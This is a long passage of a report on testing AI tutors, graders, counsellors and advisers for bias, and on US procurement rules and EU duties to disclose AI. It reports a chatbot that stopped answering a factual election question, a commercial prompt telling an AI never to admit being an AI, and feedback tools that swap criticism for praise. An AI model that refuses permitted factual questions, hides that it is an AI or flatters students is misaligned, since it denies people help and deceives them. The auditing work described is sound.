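### Written feedback

The main study of feedback, *Marked Pedagogies* (Tan, Phalen and Demszky, 2026), examined the words models choose. The researchers gave 600 persuasive essays by American eighth-graders (about 13 years old) to four models: GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B. Half the essays were about compulsory community service, and half argued that a face-like shape on Mars is a natural landform. Each model commented on every essay with no information about the student, and again after the researchers added a sentence such as "The student is Black / African American."

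The comments differed in subject as well as tone. GPT-4o's feedback for a student labelled as an English language learner included "Remember to capitalize 'I' when you use it to refer to yourself." With no label, its comments were more often like "Consider adding more specific examples or evidence to strengthen this claim." Its feedback for a student labelled as Black included "Your personal story is powerful!", and GPT-3.5's feedback for a student labelled as White included advice to "avoid informal language and first-person perspective". These quotations illustrate the general pattern and may come from different essays.

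Tan and colleagues listed the 20 words most typical of the feedback for each label. The share of words from the English-learner list rose from 4.9% in feedback without a label to 8.7% in feedback with the English-learner label. For the label "Black", the share of words from its list rose from 1.0% to 2.9%. Some increase was inevitable because the researchers chose the lists from the same feedback. The counts also don't measure whether students learned less, and the models were old by 2026.

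Students labelled as Black, Hispanic, Asian, female, unmotivated or learning-disabled got more praise and less constructive criticism. A student who hears only that an essay is powerful doesn't learn how to improve it. Tan and colleagues argue that adapting to students' identities may be better than ignoring them, provided that the developer makes the approach explicit and is accountable for it.

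Names had smaller and less consistent effects than labels. The effects of labels were often about ten times as large as those associated with the students' real characteristics. A school can therefore avoid much of the problem by not sending labels to the model. It should check with the vendor whether the tool receives them, because a feedback tool connected to the school's records may do so without a teacher typing them in.

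To test a feedback tool, a school can run 50 essays through it with and without each student label on file. Two teachers who don't know which version they are reading then sort the comments into spelling and grammar, structure, argument and evidence, and plain praise. Extra grammar comments may help a student who is learning English, but the student loses out if they replace comments on argument.

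### Grading

An essay grader can penalise a group of students without being told who belongs to it, because their writing differs. Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026), in *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, wrote correct answers to 20 questions each in maths, programming and essay writing. They made three more versions of each answer with the same content, one with grammar errors, one in informal language and one in phrasing typical of non-native speakers. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B marked all 240 answers out of 10, under explicit instructions not to penalise grammar, informal language or style.

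| Change to the essay | Points lost with Llama | Points lost with Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Informal language | 1.90 | 1.20 |
| Non-native phrasing | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| Grammar errors | 0.60 | 0.30 |

All six penalties for essays were statistically significant. In maths and programming, the only significant penalty was Qwen's 0.40 points for non-native phrasing in maths. Wording has more room to affect the mark when a grader is judging an argument than when it is checking an equation, which is still correct if slang surrounds it. The effect size for Llama implies that nearly every informal essay lost close to two points.

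The models marked essays down for slang, which a teacher might reasonably do, but the mark scheme in their instructions ruled that out. The sample was small and artificial, and the researchers set the reference marks themselves. They didn't have independent teachers mark the rewritten essays, so some versions may have been less precise as well as less polished than the originals.

*Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (2026) found a similar problem in real essays. It tested a fine-tuned open model on 12,100 essays from TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. The model's scores were consistently too high or too low depending on the writer's first language, even among writers in the same proficiency band. Its good overall accuracy could have hidden this.

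*LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026) suggests using a small set of essays marked by people to estimate and correct a model's errors on each trait in the mark scheme separately. This can fix a grader that is too strict with everyone, but not necessarily a gap between groups. Suppose a model marks fluent writers 0.2 points too low and second-language writers 1.2 points too low. If each group wrote half of the essays, adding the average error of 0.7 to every mark would still leave a one-point gap. Adding more to second-language writers' marks would close it, but students' marks would then depend on their background.

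A school needs fewer pairs to test marks than to test yes-or-no decisions, because each pair shows the size of the difference. The number is roughly

n ≈ 7.84 × s² / d²

where d is the gap the school wants to detect and s is the standard deviation of the differences within pairs. If s is one point, about 31 essays in two styles are enough to detect a half-point gap, and about 125 to detect a quarter-point one, with the usual 80% chance.

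General accuracy is a problem too. The University of Cambridge's *AI not yet good enough to mark university essays* (2026) describes a Cambridge-led test of three leading systems, including the latest versions of Claude and ChatGPT as of April 2026, on more than 750 undergraduate essays. The systems gave the same degree class as human markers only about half the time and often misjudged the best and worst work. A grader that gives nearly everyone a middling mark would show small gaps between groups because it hardly distinguishes between students.

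### Advice on courses and school tracks

*Sociodemographic Biases in Educational Counselling by Large Language Models* (Adamczyk, Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, including GPT-5.2, Grok 4.1 Fast and two from DeepSeek, on 900 short descriptions of American students. Each description appeared in separate versions with the words "a student" and with each of 14 labels for race and sex, social class or immigrant background. The models chose between four options on matters such as university, advanced classes and discipline, giving 243,000 responses.

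Social class had a large effect when the description of a student contained little except the label. On a four-point scale for plans after graduation, low-income students scored 0.59 points below those described simply as "a student", and affluent students scored 0.39 above, a gap of nearly one point. Immigrant students scored 0.34 lower for gifted programmes, while Asian students generally got more favourable advice.

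This study also tested whether identity matters less when the model has evidence about the student. With vague descriptions, such as "hardworking and engaged", stating an identity instead of just "a student" shifted the result by an average of 0.19 points, up or down. With concrete records of marks and attendance, the average shift was 0.07. For social class, it fell from 0.31 with almost no information to 0.08 with an average school record.

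Evidence about a student didn't always reduce bias. When models judged whether a student's problems came from lack of effort, vague praise made them harsher on immigrant students by 0.25 points. With an average record, they were 0.30 points more sympathetic to immigrant students than to an unlabelled student. DeepSeek Reasoner still rated labelled students 0.29 points higher on average when given an average record. It favoured White students and other racial groups over "a student", so some of the effect came from having a label at all. A tester should therefore compare groups with each other as well as with an unlabelled student.

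GPT-5.2 had the smallest differences, with a significant effect only for working-class students, while Grok had the largest gap between social classes. The study used invented students and limited the models to single-letter answers, whereas a student in a real counselling conversation could add information.

A school can require its assistant to look at marks, attendance and courses taken before recommending anything, and to ask for them if they are missing. The assistant should ignore family income unless the question is about financial help. Students with the same record should then get the same options, including the most ambitious one they qualify for.

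### How human teachers compare

Teachers show some of the same biases as models, but studies rarely test both on the same task. Adamczyk and colleagues compared their results with earlier research on teachers. The models' low ratings for poorer students matched that research, but their favourable university advice for African American girls did not. Tan and colleagues cite research in which teachers, especially White teachers, give minority students more praise and less criticism, partly because they fear seeming racist. Neither study had teachers judge the same cases as the models, so neither can show whether teachers or models are more biased.

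An older study did compare marks on the same work, but the human marks came from trained raters, not the students' own teachers. The testing organisation ETS had GPT-4o score 13,121 student essays that people had already marked, according to The Hechinger Report. GPT-4o gave Asian American students lower marks than the human raters did, though their essays still scored highest. FutureEd notes that people gave 732 essays the top mark and GPT-4o gave it to only three, which might explain much of the penalty. If so, a grader can create a gap between groups just by rarely giving top marks, because some groups have more students near the top.

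Human judgement also varies. In *Teachers' leniency*, Dagorn, Parkes and Prati had more than 1,600 French teachers judge the same invented school records to measure how much of their disagreement came from the teachers themselves. Teachers' bias doesn't always hurt minorities. In *Discrimination in Grading?*, Bredtmann, Otten and Vonnahme (2026) found that the gap between minority and majority students in Germany was smaller in teachers' ratings than in anonymously marked tests. A school can test whether a model is fairer than its staff by giving both the same pairs of essays.

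### What a teacher must see before a grade counts

Having a teacher approve each AI mark is weaker protection than it sounds. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed 1,339 Greek teachers an exercise marked 5 out of 10, supposedly by either a colleague or an AI. A list showed which of the five answers were correct, so the teachers could easily work out the right mark, which was 8 for some of them and 2 for others.

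When the mark was too harsh, teachers' own marks were off by an average of 1.58 points if it was labelled as an AI's and 1.38 if it was labelled as a colleague's. After adjusting for differences between teachers, the researchers estimated the gap at 0.30 points, or 22%. When the mark was too generous, the label made no detectable difference. Real essays have no list of right answers, so mistakes in their marks are probably harder to spot. Style bias also tends to make marks too harsh.

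Before a grade counts, the teacher should therefore have:

- the student's original work, not only a summary or a corrected version
- the mark scheme, and the teacher's own provisional mark, recorded before the AI's mark appears
- the AI's mark for each criterion, with the passage that supports it
- a record of how far the AI's past marks differed from teachers' marks, including for second-language writers

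Teachers can absorb a model's bias even if they mark first, as participants did in Glickman and Sharot's experiments, where they answered before seeing the model's judgement. Marking first also removes much of the time saved by using AI. For practice essays that don't count towards final results, the school could let students see AI comments straight away and have a teacher check a sample.

As of January 2026, England's exams regulator, Ofqual, did not permit AI as the sole marker of work for qualifications, according to Gateway Qualifications' *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners’ work*. The rule covers work that a school or college marks itself, because Ofqual defines an assessor as a person. RM's *The implications of Ofqual’s AI policy update for digital assessment* reports that Ofqual has issued an update on its approach to AI, so schools should check the current rule with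 their awarding body.

### What to test before use, and what to tell families

England's Department for Education's *Generative AI* product safety standards, updated in January 2026, apply mainly to suppliers. They expect testing with "a diverse and realistic range of potential users and use cases", and again before the release of each new version or model. They do not set a maximum gap between groups. A school can ask the supplier for the results behind each of these checks, then repeat a small version with its own prompts and students' past work:

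| Use | What to keep the same | What to change | When to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tutoring | The question and the student's mistakes | First language, name | One group gets less guidance after the same mistake |
| Feedback | The essay | Any label in the school's records | Comments on argument disappear |
| Grading | The content | Writing style | Marks move for something outside the mark scheme |
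| Counselling | Marks, attendance and courses taken | Social class, race, immigrant background | The recommended level changes |

Each test also needs a positive control, such as a better argument or a weaker school record.

Under the standards, tutors should start with hints and show a full solution only after the student has made a genuine attempt. A school should check that tutors do this for every group, since Zhao and colleagues found that some gave away answers more readily to some groups than to others. The standards also rule out flattery, so a feedback tool that replaces criticism with praise could fail for that reason too.

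The department expects products to show students and parents a clear privacy notice at regular intervals, in language suited to the student's age. The notice should explain what data the product collects, and why and how it uses them. Writing this notice is a good time to check whether the model receives data on ethnicity, disability or family income. The standards also call for a formal complaints process and note that UK data protection law requires organisations to tell people about automated decision-making, including the logic involved and the likely consequences. EU law has separate rules for high-risk uses of AI in education.

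These expectations do not guarantee that parents hear about every AI feature. In April 2026 a member of parliament asked whether the government was ensuring that schools and parents knew about, and consented to, AI features in platforms such as Google Workspace for Education. In reply, the minister emphasised safety and referred to the product standards, according to Parallel Parliament's *Primary Education* (2026).

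A school's notice can be more direct and might read: "An AI tool suggests comments on your draft. Your teacher reads your essay and decides the mark. You can ask your teacher to explain it, or ask for another teacher to mark your work." The school must then be able to keep that promise. Ofqual's head told MPs that students taking important exams should be able to ask why they got a particular mark, and that appeals would be "complex and difficult" if AI had been the main marker (Sky News, *'Cause for anxiety' over AI being used by students to cheat*, 2026). A teacher who has recorded a mark and the reasons for it can explain it without relying on a justification the model writes afterwards.

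## Testing assistants that advise on money, health, law and public questions

A tester can directly compare two refunds or two grades because each is a single value, but advice comes as several paragraphs of text. If a customer asks what to do with £10,000, investing it, saving it and paying it into a pension could all be reasonable, so two answers can differ without either being wrong. An answer may also do harm by leaving out an option, such as the pension, and a customer who never hears about that option has no reason to complain.

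### A way to score advice

The tester can reduce each answer to a few things that people can count. Before the test, a qualified adviser lists the options that a good answer should mention and the range of risk that would suit the customer. The tester removes names and pronouns from the answers. Two people then record, for each one:

- the main action it recommends
- its level of ambition or risk, on a fixed scale
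- the options on the list that it omits
- its caveats, and whether they apply to this customer

Suppose a bank sends its assistant the same question from Daniel and from Sarah: "I'm 35, with a steady job, no debts and enough savings for emergencies. I've inherited £10,000 and won't need it for 20 years. What should I do with it?" The adviser lists five options: a pension, a stock market fund, bonds, a tax-free account and a savings account. The risk scale runs from 0 for cash to 3 for a single company's shares, and the adviser considers 1 or 2 suitable. The answers might score like this:

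| What to record | Answer to Daniel | Answer to Sarah |
|---|---|---|
| Main action | Invest in a stock market fund | Put it in a savings account |
| Risk level | 2 | 0 |
| Options omitted | Bonds | Bonds, pension, stock market fund |
| Caveats | Investments can fall in value | Investments can fall in value; talk to your family first |

The answer Sarah gets sounds prudent and contains nothing false, but the risk level it recommends is too low for money she can leave invested for 20 years. The assistant also tells her to talk to her family, though nothing in the question explains why.

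One pair could differ by chance, so the bank needs many questions. It should also send some of them twice under the same name to see how much the answers vary by chance. Suppose that in 200 pairs the stock market fund appears only in Daniel's answer 50 times and only in Sarah's 20 times. Chance would rarely produce that gap of 30 in 200, or 15 percentage points. As a positive control, the bank can change "20 years" to "six months", which should lower the risk level for both customers.

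The suitable range matters because cautious advice isn't always worse. If the answers to Daniel averaged 3 and the answers to Sarah averaged 1, the men would be getting the bad advice.

### Financial advice to men and women in India

*The Indian Financial Automated Advice Bias (IFAAB) Dataset* (Mahajan, 2026) is the largest recent test of financial advice. It contains 31,734 answers from GPT-4o to invented Indian customers who made the same request but differed in sex, age, education, employment, caste or home district. The model also had to estimate each customer's wealth, monthly income and savings before and after following the advice. Mahajan called the sum of these three figures "total resources".

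One part of the dataset, with 1,404 answers, left out caste and district. It produced the widely different averages below, in rupees.

| Average total resources | Women | Men | Men's figure is higher by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the advice | 165,400 | 264,700 | 60% |
| After the advice | 263,600 | 386,900 | 47% |
| Gain | 98,200 | 122,200 | 24% |

About four-fifths of the final gap existed before the model gave any advice, because it had assumed the men were richer. A few very large estimates also pulled up the averages. The median man ended with 20% more than the median woman.

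The advice itself also differed. Men more often got advice about learning new skills, starting a business, investing, property and retirement planning, while women more often got advice about emergency funds, community support, working from home and basic financial literacy. Another language model made these comparisons, and a human review of 200 cases matched 97% of its assessments. Counting keywords showed little difference between the advice given to men and women, probably because two answers can mention the same topic but recommend different things.

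Naming the customer's district in the request may not have reduced the bias. The gap in average final resources fell to 7.9% when the district was named, and Mahajan concludes that the model relies more on sex when the request omits where a person lives. But the customers in that part of the dataset were all 25, while the others were aged 18 to 70 and the oldest had by far the largest estimated fortunes. Among 25-year-olds, the median gap was 6.7% without a district and 15.4% with one.

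The district answers give better evidence about the advice because men and women started with almost the same resources. The men still gained about 10% more than the women (52,100 rupees against 47,200).

Caste also changed the advice. Government schemes came up in 70.7% of answers to customers from the Scheduled Castes, historically excluded groups with special protection under Indian law, and in 34.0% of answers to customers in the General category, which has no such protection. Mentioning the schemes could help customers who qualify. Investment products still appeared in 96.9% of answers to Scheduled Caste customers, so the schemes were mostly suggested in addition to investments, not instead of them.

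The study tested one model, released in 2024, and the rupee figures do not come from real people's finances. It collected only one answer for each customer profile, so it could not measure how much the advice would vary for the same customer. A bank that repeats the test should state the customer's finances in the question so that the model has less to invent.

The adviser's identity, as well as the customer's, can bias the advice. *When Personalization Becomes Bias* (2026) asked models to play a Christian, Hindu or Muslim financial adviser to a client whose religion the prompt did not mention. The adviser's religion biased the advice in 21 of 27 scenarios, which covered shares, a house purchase and life insurance. The models tended to assume that the client shared the adviser's religion. A bank that gives its assistant a detailed persona should therefore score the advice with and without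 that persona.

### Health advice

Advice on how soon a patient should get help is easy to score because it falls on a scale. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* offers a design other testers can copy. The researchers wrote 30 cases from 21 fields of medicine, each in one version with only symptoms and history and another with test results and examination findings. They used clinical guidelines to set the correct advice for each case on a four-level scale, from monitoring at home to going to the emergency department. They then varied the patient's race and sex, barriers to getting care, and details that might anchor the model on the wrong level. Testers can use this design to compare the advice given for different versions of the same case. They can also count advice that is not urgent enough separately from advice that is too urgent, which is usually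 less dangerous.

*Should we leave paediatric emergency triage to artificial intelligence?* found no meaningful difference by sex. ChatGPT 4o assigned the right urgency to 75.9% of 721 girls and 76.3% of 784 boys. Nurses were right for 53.5% of girls and 52.7% of boys, and Grok 3 for 47.3% and 46.8%. A rough calculation from these numbers rules out a gap of more than about five percentage points for ChatGPT. Equal accuracy could still hide a difference if most errors underestimated urgency for girls and overestimated it for boys. The study covered hospital triage, where the information is more orderly than in a worried parent's message.

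The evidence is less reassuring when the model reads the patient's own words. *Same Illness, Different Voice* (2026) retold whole medical cases as different patients might tell them, without stating anyone's race or income, and found that clinical models became less accurate. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (2025) found that chatbots applied different standards to patients of different ethnicities when recommending medical help, even though only the patients' writing style hinted at who they were. Customer service tests similarly show small gaps on tidy rewritten text and larger ones with real people.

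Correct advice can also be harder for some patients to use. *Dr. Bias* (Kondrup and Imouza, 2025) compared language models' answers to medical questions from patients of different sexes, ages and ethnicities, and found that Indigenous and intersex patients got more complex and less readable text. The study is exploratory and did not measure whether patients understood less. A health service can check this by asking a few patients from each group to read an answer and explain in their own words what they should do and by when.

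### Law, benefits and pay

Legal and benefits advice involves both rules, which have right answers, and choices, which may not. If a tenant asks what to do after the council stops their housing benefit, the deadline for challenging the decision is a fact, but whether to challenge it is a judgement. The tester should score what the assistant says about the rules separately from its advice on the choice.

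Omissions probably do the most harm here. A checklist for the tenant's question might include the right to challenge the decision, the deadline, the evidence to send and where to get free help. Suppose the assistant omits the deadline in 4 of 100 answers to fluent writers and 12 of 100 answers to people writing in a second language. If the other three items showed no gap, averaging all four would reduce this eight-point gap to two points. The results should report the deadline separately because a tenant who misses it may lose the benefit.

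Tonneau and colleagues ran the broadest test of legal and salary advice and found that the race models favoured depended on the cue used to signal race, such as a name. A council that tests only with names therefore can't conclude that its assistant treats people equally when giving legal advice.

Advice on pay is the easiest to compare, because the answer can be a number. The tester sends pairs of prompts that give the same job, experience and city but different names, and asks what salary to request. If the difference within pairs has a standard deviation of £3,000, about 280 pairs are enough for an 80% chance of detecting an average gap of £500.

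Other career advice needs the full scoring method. The studies by Abeliuk and colleagues and by Amiri-Margavi and colleagues looked mostly at language, such as positive or hedging words. But an encouraging answer can still steer someone to a lower-paid job, so the tester should also record the seniority and pay of every job the answer suggests.

### Measuring a political slant

People also ask public bodies' assistants about contested policies, and the answers may be slanted. The experiments with writing assistants found that users often fail to notice a slant, so organisations have to measure it.

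The oldest approach is to give the model a political questionnaire. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) used the Political Compass Test, which places people on one scale from left to right and another from authoritarian to libertarian. It tested eight Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models in 14 languages, sampling 300 combinations of framing, instructions, answer format and other details. Most models scored as left and libertarian on average, but the wording of the instructions, the language and the answer format greatly changed the results. A single questionnaire score may therefore depend as much on how the test is given as on the model.

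Other methods use real political material. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (Chen and Elderson Nosti, 2026) compares votes predicted by models with how parties actually voted. This shows how close a model is to parties that people recognise, but it doesn't reflect typical use, since few users ask a council's assistant how to vote on a bill.

*A Multifaceted Analysis of Social Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) tested models on a task closer to everyday use. It asked them for neutral summaries of reports on 1,018 political events, then used software to measure how closely each summary resembled left-leaning and right-leaning coverage of the same event. Gemini's summaries resembled both kinds of coverage more closely than other models' summaries did, so similarity also reflects how thoroughly a summary covers the news.

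In tests published in October and November 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic asked assistants about the same issue from different political positions and had a language model grade the answers.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | About 500 on 100 topics, each asked in five ways from strongly liberal to strongly conservative | 1,350 pairs on 150 topics, each pair asking for similar help from opposing sides |
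| What the grader looks for | Opinions given as the model's own, one-sided coverage, dismissing the user's view, amplifying the user's anger, unjustified refusals | Equally good help for both sides, recognition of opposing arguments, refusals |

OpenAI's method can find a fault in a single answer, such as echoing a user's anger. Anthropic's method compares two answers, so it is better at catching a model that writes a strong essay for one side and a weak one for the other.

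Both tests are open to objections. Each company designed its test for its own product and graded the answers with its own model, which may share the product's blind spots. Most of the topics come from American politics. OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers showed political bias, but most chats have nothing to do with politics, so readers can learn little from that rate about how often its political answers are biased. A test run entirely from an empty account would also miss the lean towards users' own parties that Princeton researchers found when ChatGPT's memory was on.

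*Poli-Bias* (2026) tested models on pairs of scenarios about international conflicts that were identical except that the countries were swapped. It also used control pairs to measure how much scores varied for other reasons. Two large Qwen3.5 models had the biggest gaps between the real and control pairs, largely because they sometimes rejected a scenario's premise for one country and accepted it for the other. They did this in 22.3% and 14.2% of pairs, compared with at most 2.8% for the other models. Removing the pairs with refusals or rejected premises greatly reduced their bias scores, which is one more reason for an audit to report refusals separately.

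### What counts as neutral

Every one of these tests assumes some idea of neutrality, and people disagree about which is right.

One idea is to give each side equal space. This suits a question about values, such as whether a town should raise parking charges to pay for buses. It works badly when the evidence strongly favours one side, because an answer that gives half its length to the claim that vaccines cause autism misleads people. Somebody also has to choose the sides. Two may be enough for a yes-or-no referendum, but a debate about housing policy can have five serious positions, and giving equal space to two of them leaves out the other three.

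Another approach is to follow expert consensus. This works well for questions about vaccines, and it gives the organisation a basis for defending its answers when a user complains. But experts have no special authority over values. Economists can estimate how many people a parking charge would deter from driving, but their expertise doesn't settle how to weigh cleaner air against the cost to a night-shift worker. Consensus can also be wrong, slow to change or hard to establish, and on some subjects people disagree about who counts as an expert.

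The assistant can also decline to take a side, which is sensible when a user asks whom to vote for. But if it applies this rule too widely, it withholds facts that people need, as the US government's chatbot did when it stopped answering a question about fraud in the 2020 election. A neutrally worded rule can also favor one side in practice, as with the Qwen models' rejection of premises.

A council can combine these ideas by separating facts from values in each question. Its assistant would state what the evidence supports, set out the main arguments about values, and make no recommendation on the vote. People will still argue about where facts end and values begin, but the council can write down where it draws the line for the 20 or 30 subjects that residents ask about most. It has to do this before testing, because a grader that rewards equal space will mark down an answer that follows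 the evidence, and one that rewards consensus may pass an answer that treats a value judgement as settled.

### US federal purchasing rules

In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, that set two "Unbiased AI Principles" for language models bought by US federal agencies. The first, "truth-seeking", requires models to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. The second, "ideological neutrality", requires models to be nonpartisan and bars developers from deliberately building in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

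The Office of Management and Budget, which directs how agencies apply such orders, explained what to ask of vendors. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) requires new contracts for language models to cover both principles. At a minimum, an agency must request:

- the policy on acceptable use
- a summary of the model, system or data, which often includes its training, risks and test scores
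- guidance for users
- a way for users to report answers that break the principles

For riskier uses, agencies can also ask about system prompts, filters, changes by resellers and the results of bias tests. The memo gives pairs of prompts on political topics as an example of such a test, but it sets no pass mark. It exempts national security systems but encourages agencies to apply the principles to them. The memo expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

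Agencies have applied the memo to their contracts in different ways. The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) requires vendors to submit a plan for testing and reducing bias. It lists possible independent tests, including prompt pairs and checks for drift. A vendor that doesn't comply may lose the contract.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys technology for many agencies, first tightened its proposed terms and then loosened them. Its March 2026 draft asked contractors to make commercial efforts to meet the principles. The June draft removed that qualification, according to Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements*, so contractors would have had to guarantee that they met the principles. BSA, a software industry group, objected that the principles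 were infeasible.

The final clause took effect on 19 October 2026. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reported that it drops most mentions of the principles and the ban on partisan judgements. Contractors must instead use "reasonable efforts" to make the model answer factually and objectively, and must report within seven days any material change that makes its output materially more biased. The government can still test the model for bias and "unsolicited ideological content", and can suspend its use at any time. According to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, formal rulemaking will follow, so the wording may change again.

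The Pentagon has kept both principles. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, reported that a memo of 20 October calls compliance mandatory and supplies template contract terms that buyers can adapt to the risk of each purchase. A vendor may therefore have to meet differently worded terms for the same model from one purchase to the next.

Critics welcomed GSA's retreat but still saw room for political misuse. In *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026), the procurement scholar Jessica Tillipman said the changes reflected how unworkable the original requirement was. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supported testing for bias but did not know what "unsolicited ideological content" meant, and worried that officials could use the phrase to reject vendors over content they disliked. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology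 thought the shorter clause gave officials less room to do this than the drafts had, though they could still pressure a vendor.

An agency and its vendor can limit the problem by writing the test into the contract before anyone sees the model's answers. The contract would specify the questions, the graders, how to treat refusals and the largest acceptable gap between the two sides.

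## Telling people that they are dealing with an AI

A growing number of laws require that people be told when an AI is answering them, even if its answers are accurate and fair. The EU has the most detailed rule. Under Article 50(1) of its AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, providers of AI systems that deal directly with people must design those systems so that people know they are dealing with AI. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), published on 20 July, set out who has this duty and which notices are sufficient.

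### Does the assistant need a notice?

It does if the answer to the first four of these questions is yes and the answer to the last is no.

1. Is it an AI system? A language model is, but an out-of-office email or a quick reply that follows fixed rules is not.
2. Does it hold a two-way exchange? One question and one reply are enough, and the system may start the conversation. A spam filter does not count, and neither does a search tool that only finds existing pages.
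3. Is the exchange direct? A reply that an employee writes with AI help doesn't count.
4. Is it with a person? Customers, staff and professional users all count. Software that exchanges data only with other software needs no notice.
5. Would it be obvious to a reasonably well-informed, observant and careful person that this is an AI?

The duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI still applies when an employee could step in. If a chat mixes AI and human replies, the AI's messages need a notice unless employees have properly reviewed and sent them. Approving hundreds of drafts an hour without reading them probably doesn't count as proper review.

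The exception for obvious cases is narrow, and the provider has to show that it applies. The European Commission tells providers to consider everyone who is likely to use the system, then ask how much an average member of that audience would notice. That person should have almost no doubt that they are dealing with an AI. People who know that chatbots exist may still not recognise one, especially if it has a human profile picture or a natural voice.

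A coding assistant for professional developers or an internal assistant for trained staff can pass this test. A bank's public chatbot can't, because its users include elderly people and people who know little about AI. An AI tutor for schoolchildren would fail for a similar reason.

AI agents have to reveal more. An agent that emails a landlord for a customer must disclose that it is an AI and whom it is acting for. It should also identify itself to the customer again at key steps, such as when it asks for authorisation. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *What the EU's final AI transparency guidelines mean for providers and deployers* (2026) lists specific wording on agents among the clarifications and updates since the May 2026 draft.

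Systems that the law authorises for detecting or investigating crime are also exempt, unless the public can use them to report crimes. A bank's AI fraud hotline therefore still needs a notice.

### When a bought chatbot makes the buyer a provider

Article 50 doesn't explicitly apply to general-purpose models, so a bank that builds a chatbot on another company's model can't leave the notice to the model's developer.

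If a bank buys a finished chatbot and puts its own name on it, its role depends on what else it does:

| What the bank does | Its role |
|---|---|
| Builds a chatbot, or has one built, and launches it under its own name | Provider |
| Modifies a ready-made chatbot, for example with new training data, and launches it under its own name | Provider of the new system, while the vendor remains responsible for the original |
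| Uses a vendor's chatbot unchanged, under the vendor's name | Deployer |
| Adds only its own logo, system prompt and documents | Unclear |

The last case is common, and the guidelines don't settle it. Adding a logo is neither developing a system nor having one developed. But a long system prompt and a store of documents can greatly change a chatbot's behaviour, and a regulator might treat them as a modification. The bank would be wise to act as if it were the provider. Its contract can require the vendor to build in the notice and bar either party from switching it off without the other's agreement.

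The duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI can also apply to companies outside the EU. A British bank that offers its chatbot to customers in Ireland has the same duty as an Irish bank, but incidental or unforeseeable use in the EU isn't enough by itself to create that duty.

### Choosing the words

The notice has to make clear that the customer is dealing with something artificial. Some common wordings don't.

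| Notice | Enough on its own? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "You are interacting with an AI system", as a chat opens | Yes | It is plain and refers to this conversation |
| "This is an AI-powered assistant", spoken as a call begins | Yes | The caller hears it before anything else |
| "I am a digital assistant" | No | It doesn't mention AI, and a human could be an online assistant |
| "Services on this website use AI" | No | It doesn't identify which services |
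| "This system uses LLMs" | No | Many people don't know the term |
| A line in the terms of use | No | Few people read them |
| A hidden watermark | No | People can't see it |
| A tone at the start of a call | No | Callers may not know what it means |

The "digital assistant" example comes from *Interactive AI systems that interact directly with individuals*, by the Slovenian regulator AKOS. The European Commission's text rejects generic references to an "assistant". AKOS accepts "I am an AI-powered assistant", so a notice can use the word "assistant" if it also mentions AI.

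A bank could open each chat with "You are chatting with an AI system, not a person. Type 'agent' to reach an employee." Article 50 doesn't require the second sentence, but customers need to know how to reach a human if they have a right to one.

The rest of the interface shouldn't contradict the notice. If a chatbot is called Sam and has a photo of an employee, a customer who missed the notice at the start of the chat could easily think Sam is a person. Removing the photo and putting a permanent "AI" label beside the name would fix most of the problem.

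The system must also disclose that it is an AI when someone asks, or when the conversation suggests that the person is confused about this. An instruction never to admit to being an AI, like the one Lin and colleagues found in a commercial product's prompt, would breach this rule. Testers can ask "Are you human?" in every language the assistant supports. They should also try indirect cues, such as "Thanks, Sam. How long have you worked there?"

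### Timing, repetition and accessibility

People must get the notice no later than their first interaction with the system. The European Commission expects it at least once at the start of each session, and considers one prominent notice enough in most cases. Too many notices can do harm, because people learn to ignore them.

Periodic reminders are likely to be necessary where the risk of misleading people is greater. The guidelines' examples include financial, legal and health advice, insurance, and complaints handling, which would cover a chatbot dealing with a disputed £35 late fee. They also include systems used by children, elderly people, people with disabilities and people with low literacy. The guidelines set no interval for reminders, but a bank could keep a label visible throughout the chat and repeat the full notice when a customer moves from a simple question to a complaint or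 returns after a long break.

On a phone call, the notice has to be spoken at the start. Long calls may need reminders, particularly after an interruption or when the AI changes roles, for example from answering questions to taking a payment.

Notices have to meet existing EU rules on accessible websites, products and services where those apply, but Article 50 adds no accessibility standard of its own. A blind customer will miss a coloured icon unless a screen reader can announce it, and a deaf customer will miss a spoken notice, so combining text, sound and a symbol reaches more people.

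If children may use a system, even one meant for the general public, its notices must be easy for them to understand. A tutor for eight-year-olds might say, "I'm a computer program, not a person," and show a picture of a robot. The Commission also suggests giving children the information gradually, so that they remember more of it.

### Fines and legal status

A company that breaks Article 50 can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two. A large company with a turnover of €2 billion can therefore be fined up to €60 million, and a small one with a turnover of €10 million up to €300,000. National market surveillance authorities handle most cases, and anyone with grounds to suspect a violation can complain to them.

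Providers of chatbots that were already running in August 2026 got no extra time to add the notice. Providers of existing systems had until 2 December to meet a separate duty, under Article 50(2), to add machine-readable marks to AI-generated content.

The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final interpretation of the Act. The July text had to be formally adopted in all languages before it could apply, according to the European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026). By 5 November, the official page had versions in 23 languages. The duty in Article 50 applies with or without the guidelines.

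### Published text on matters of public interest

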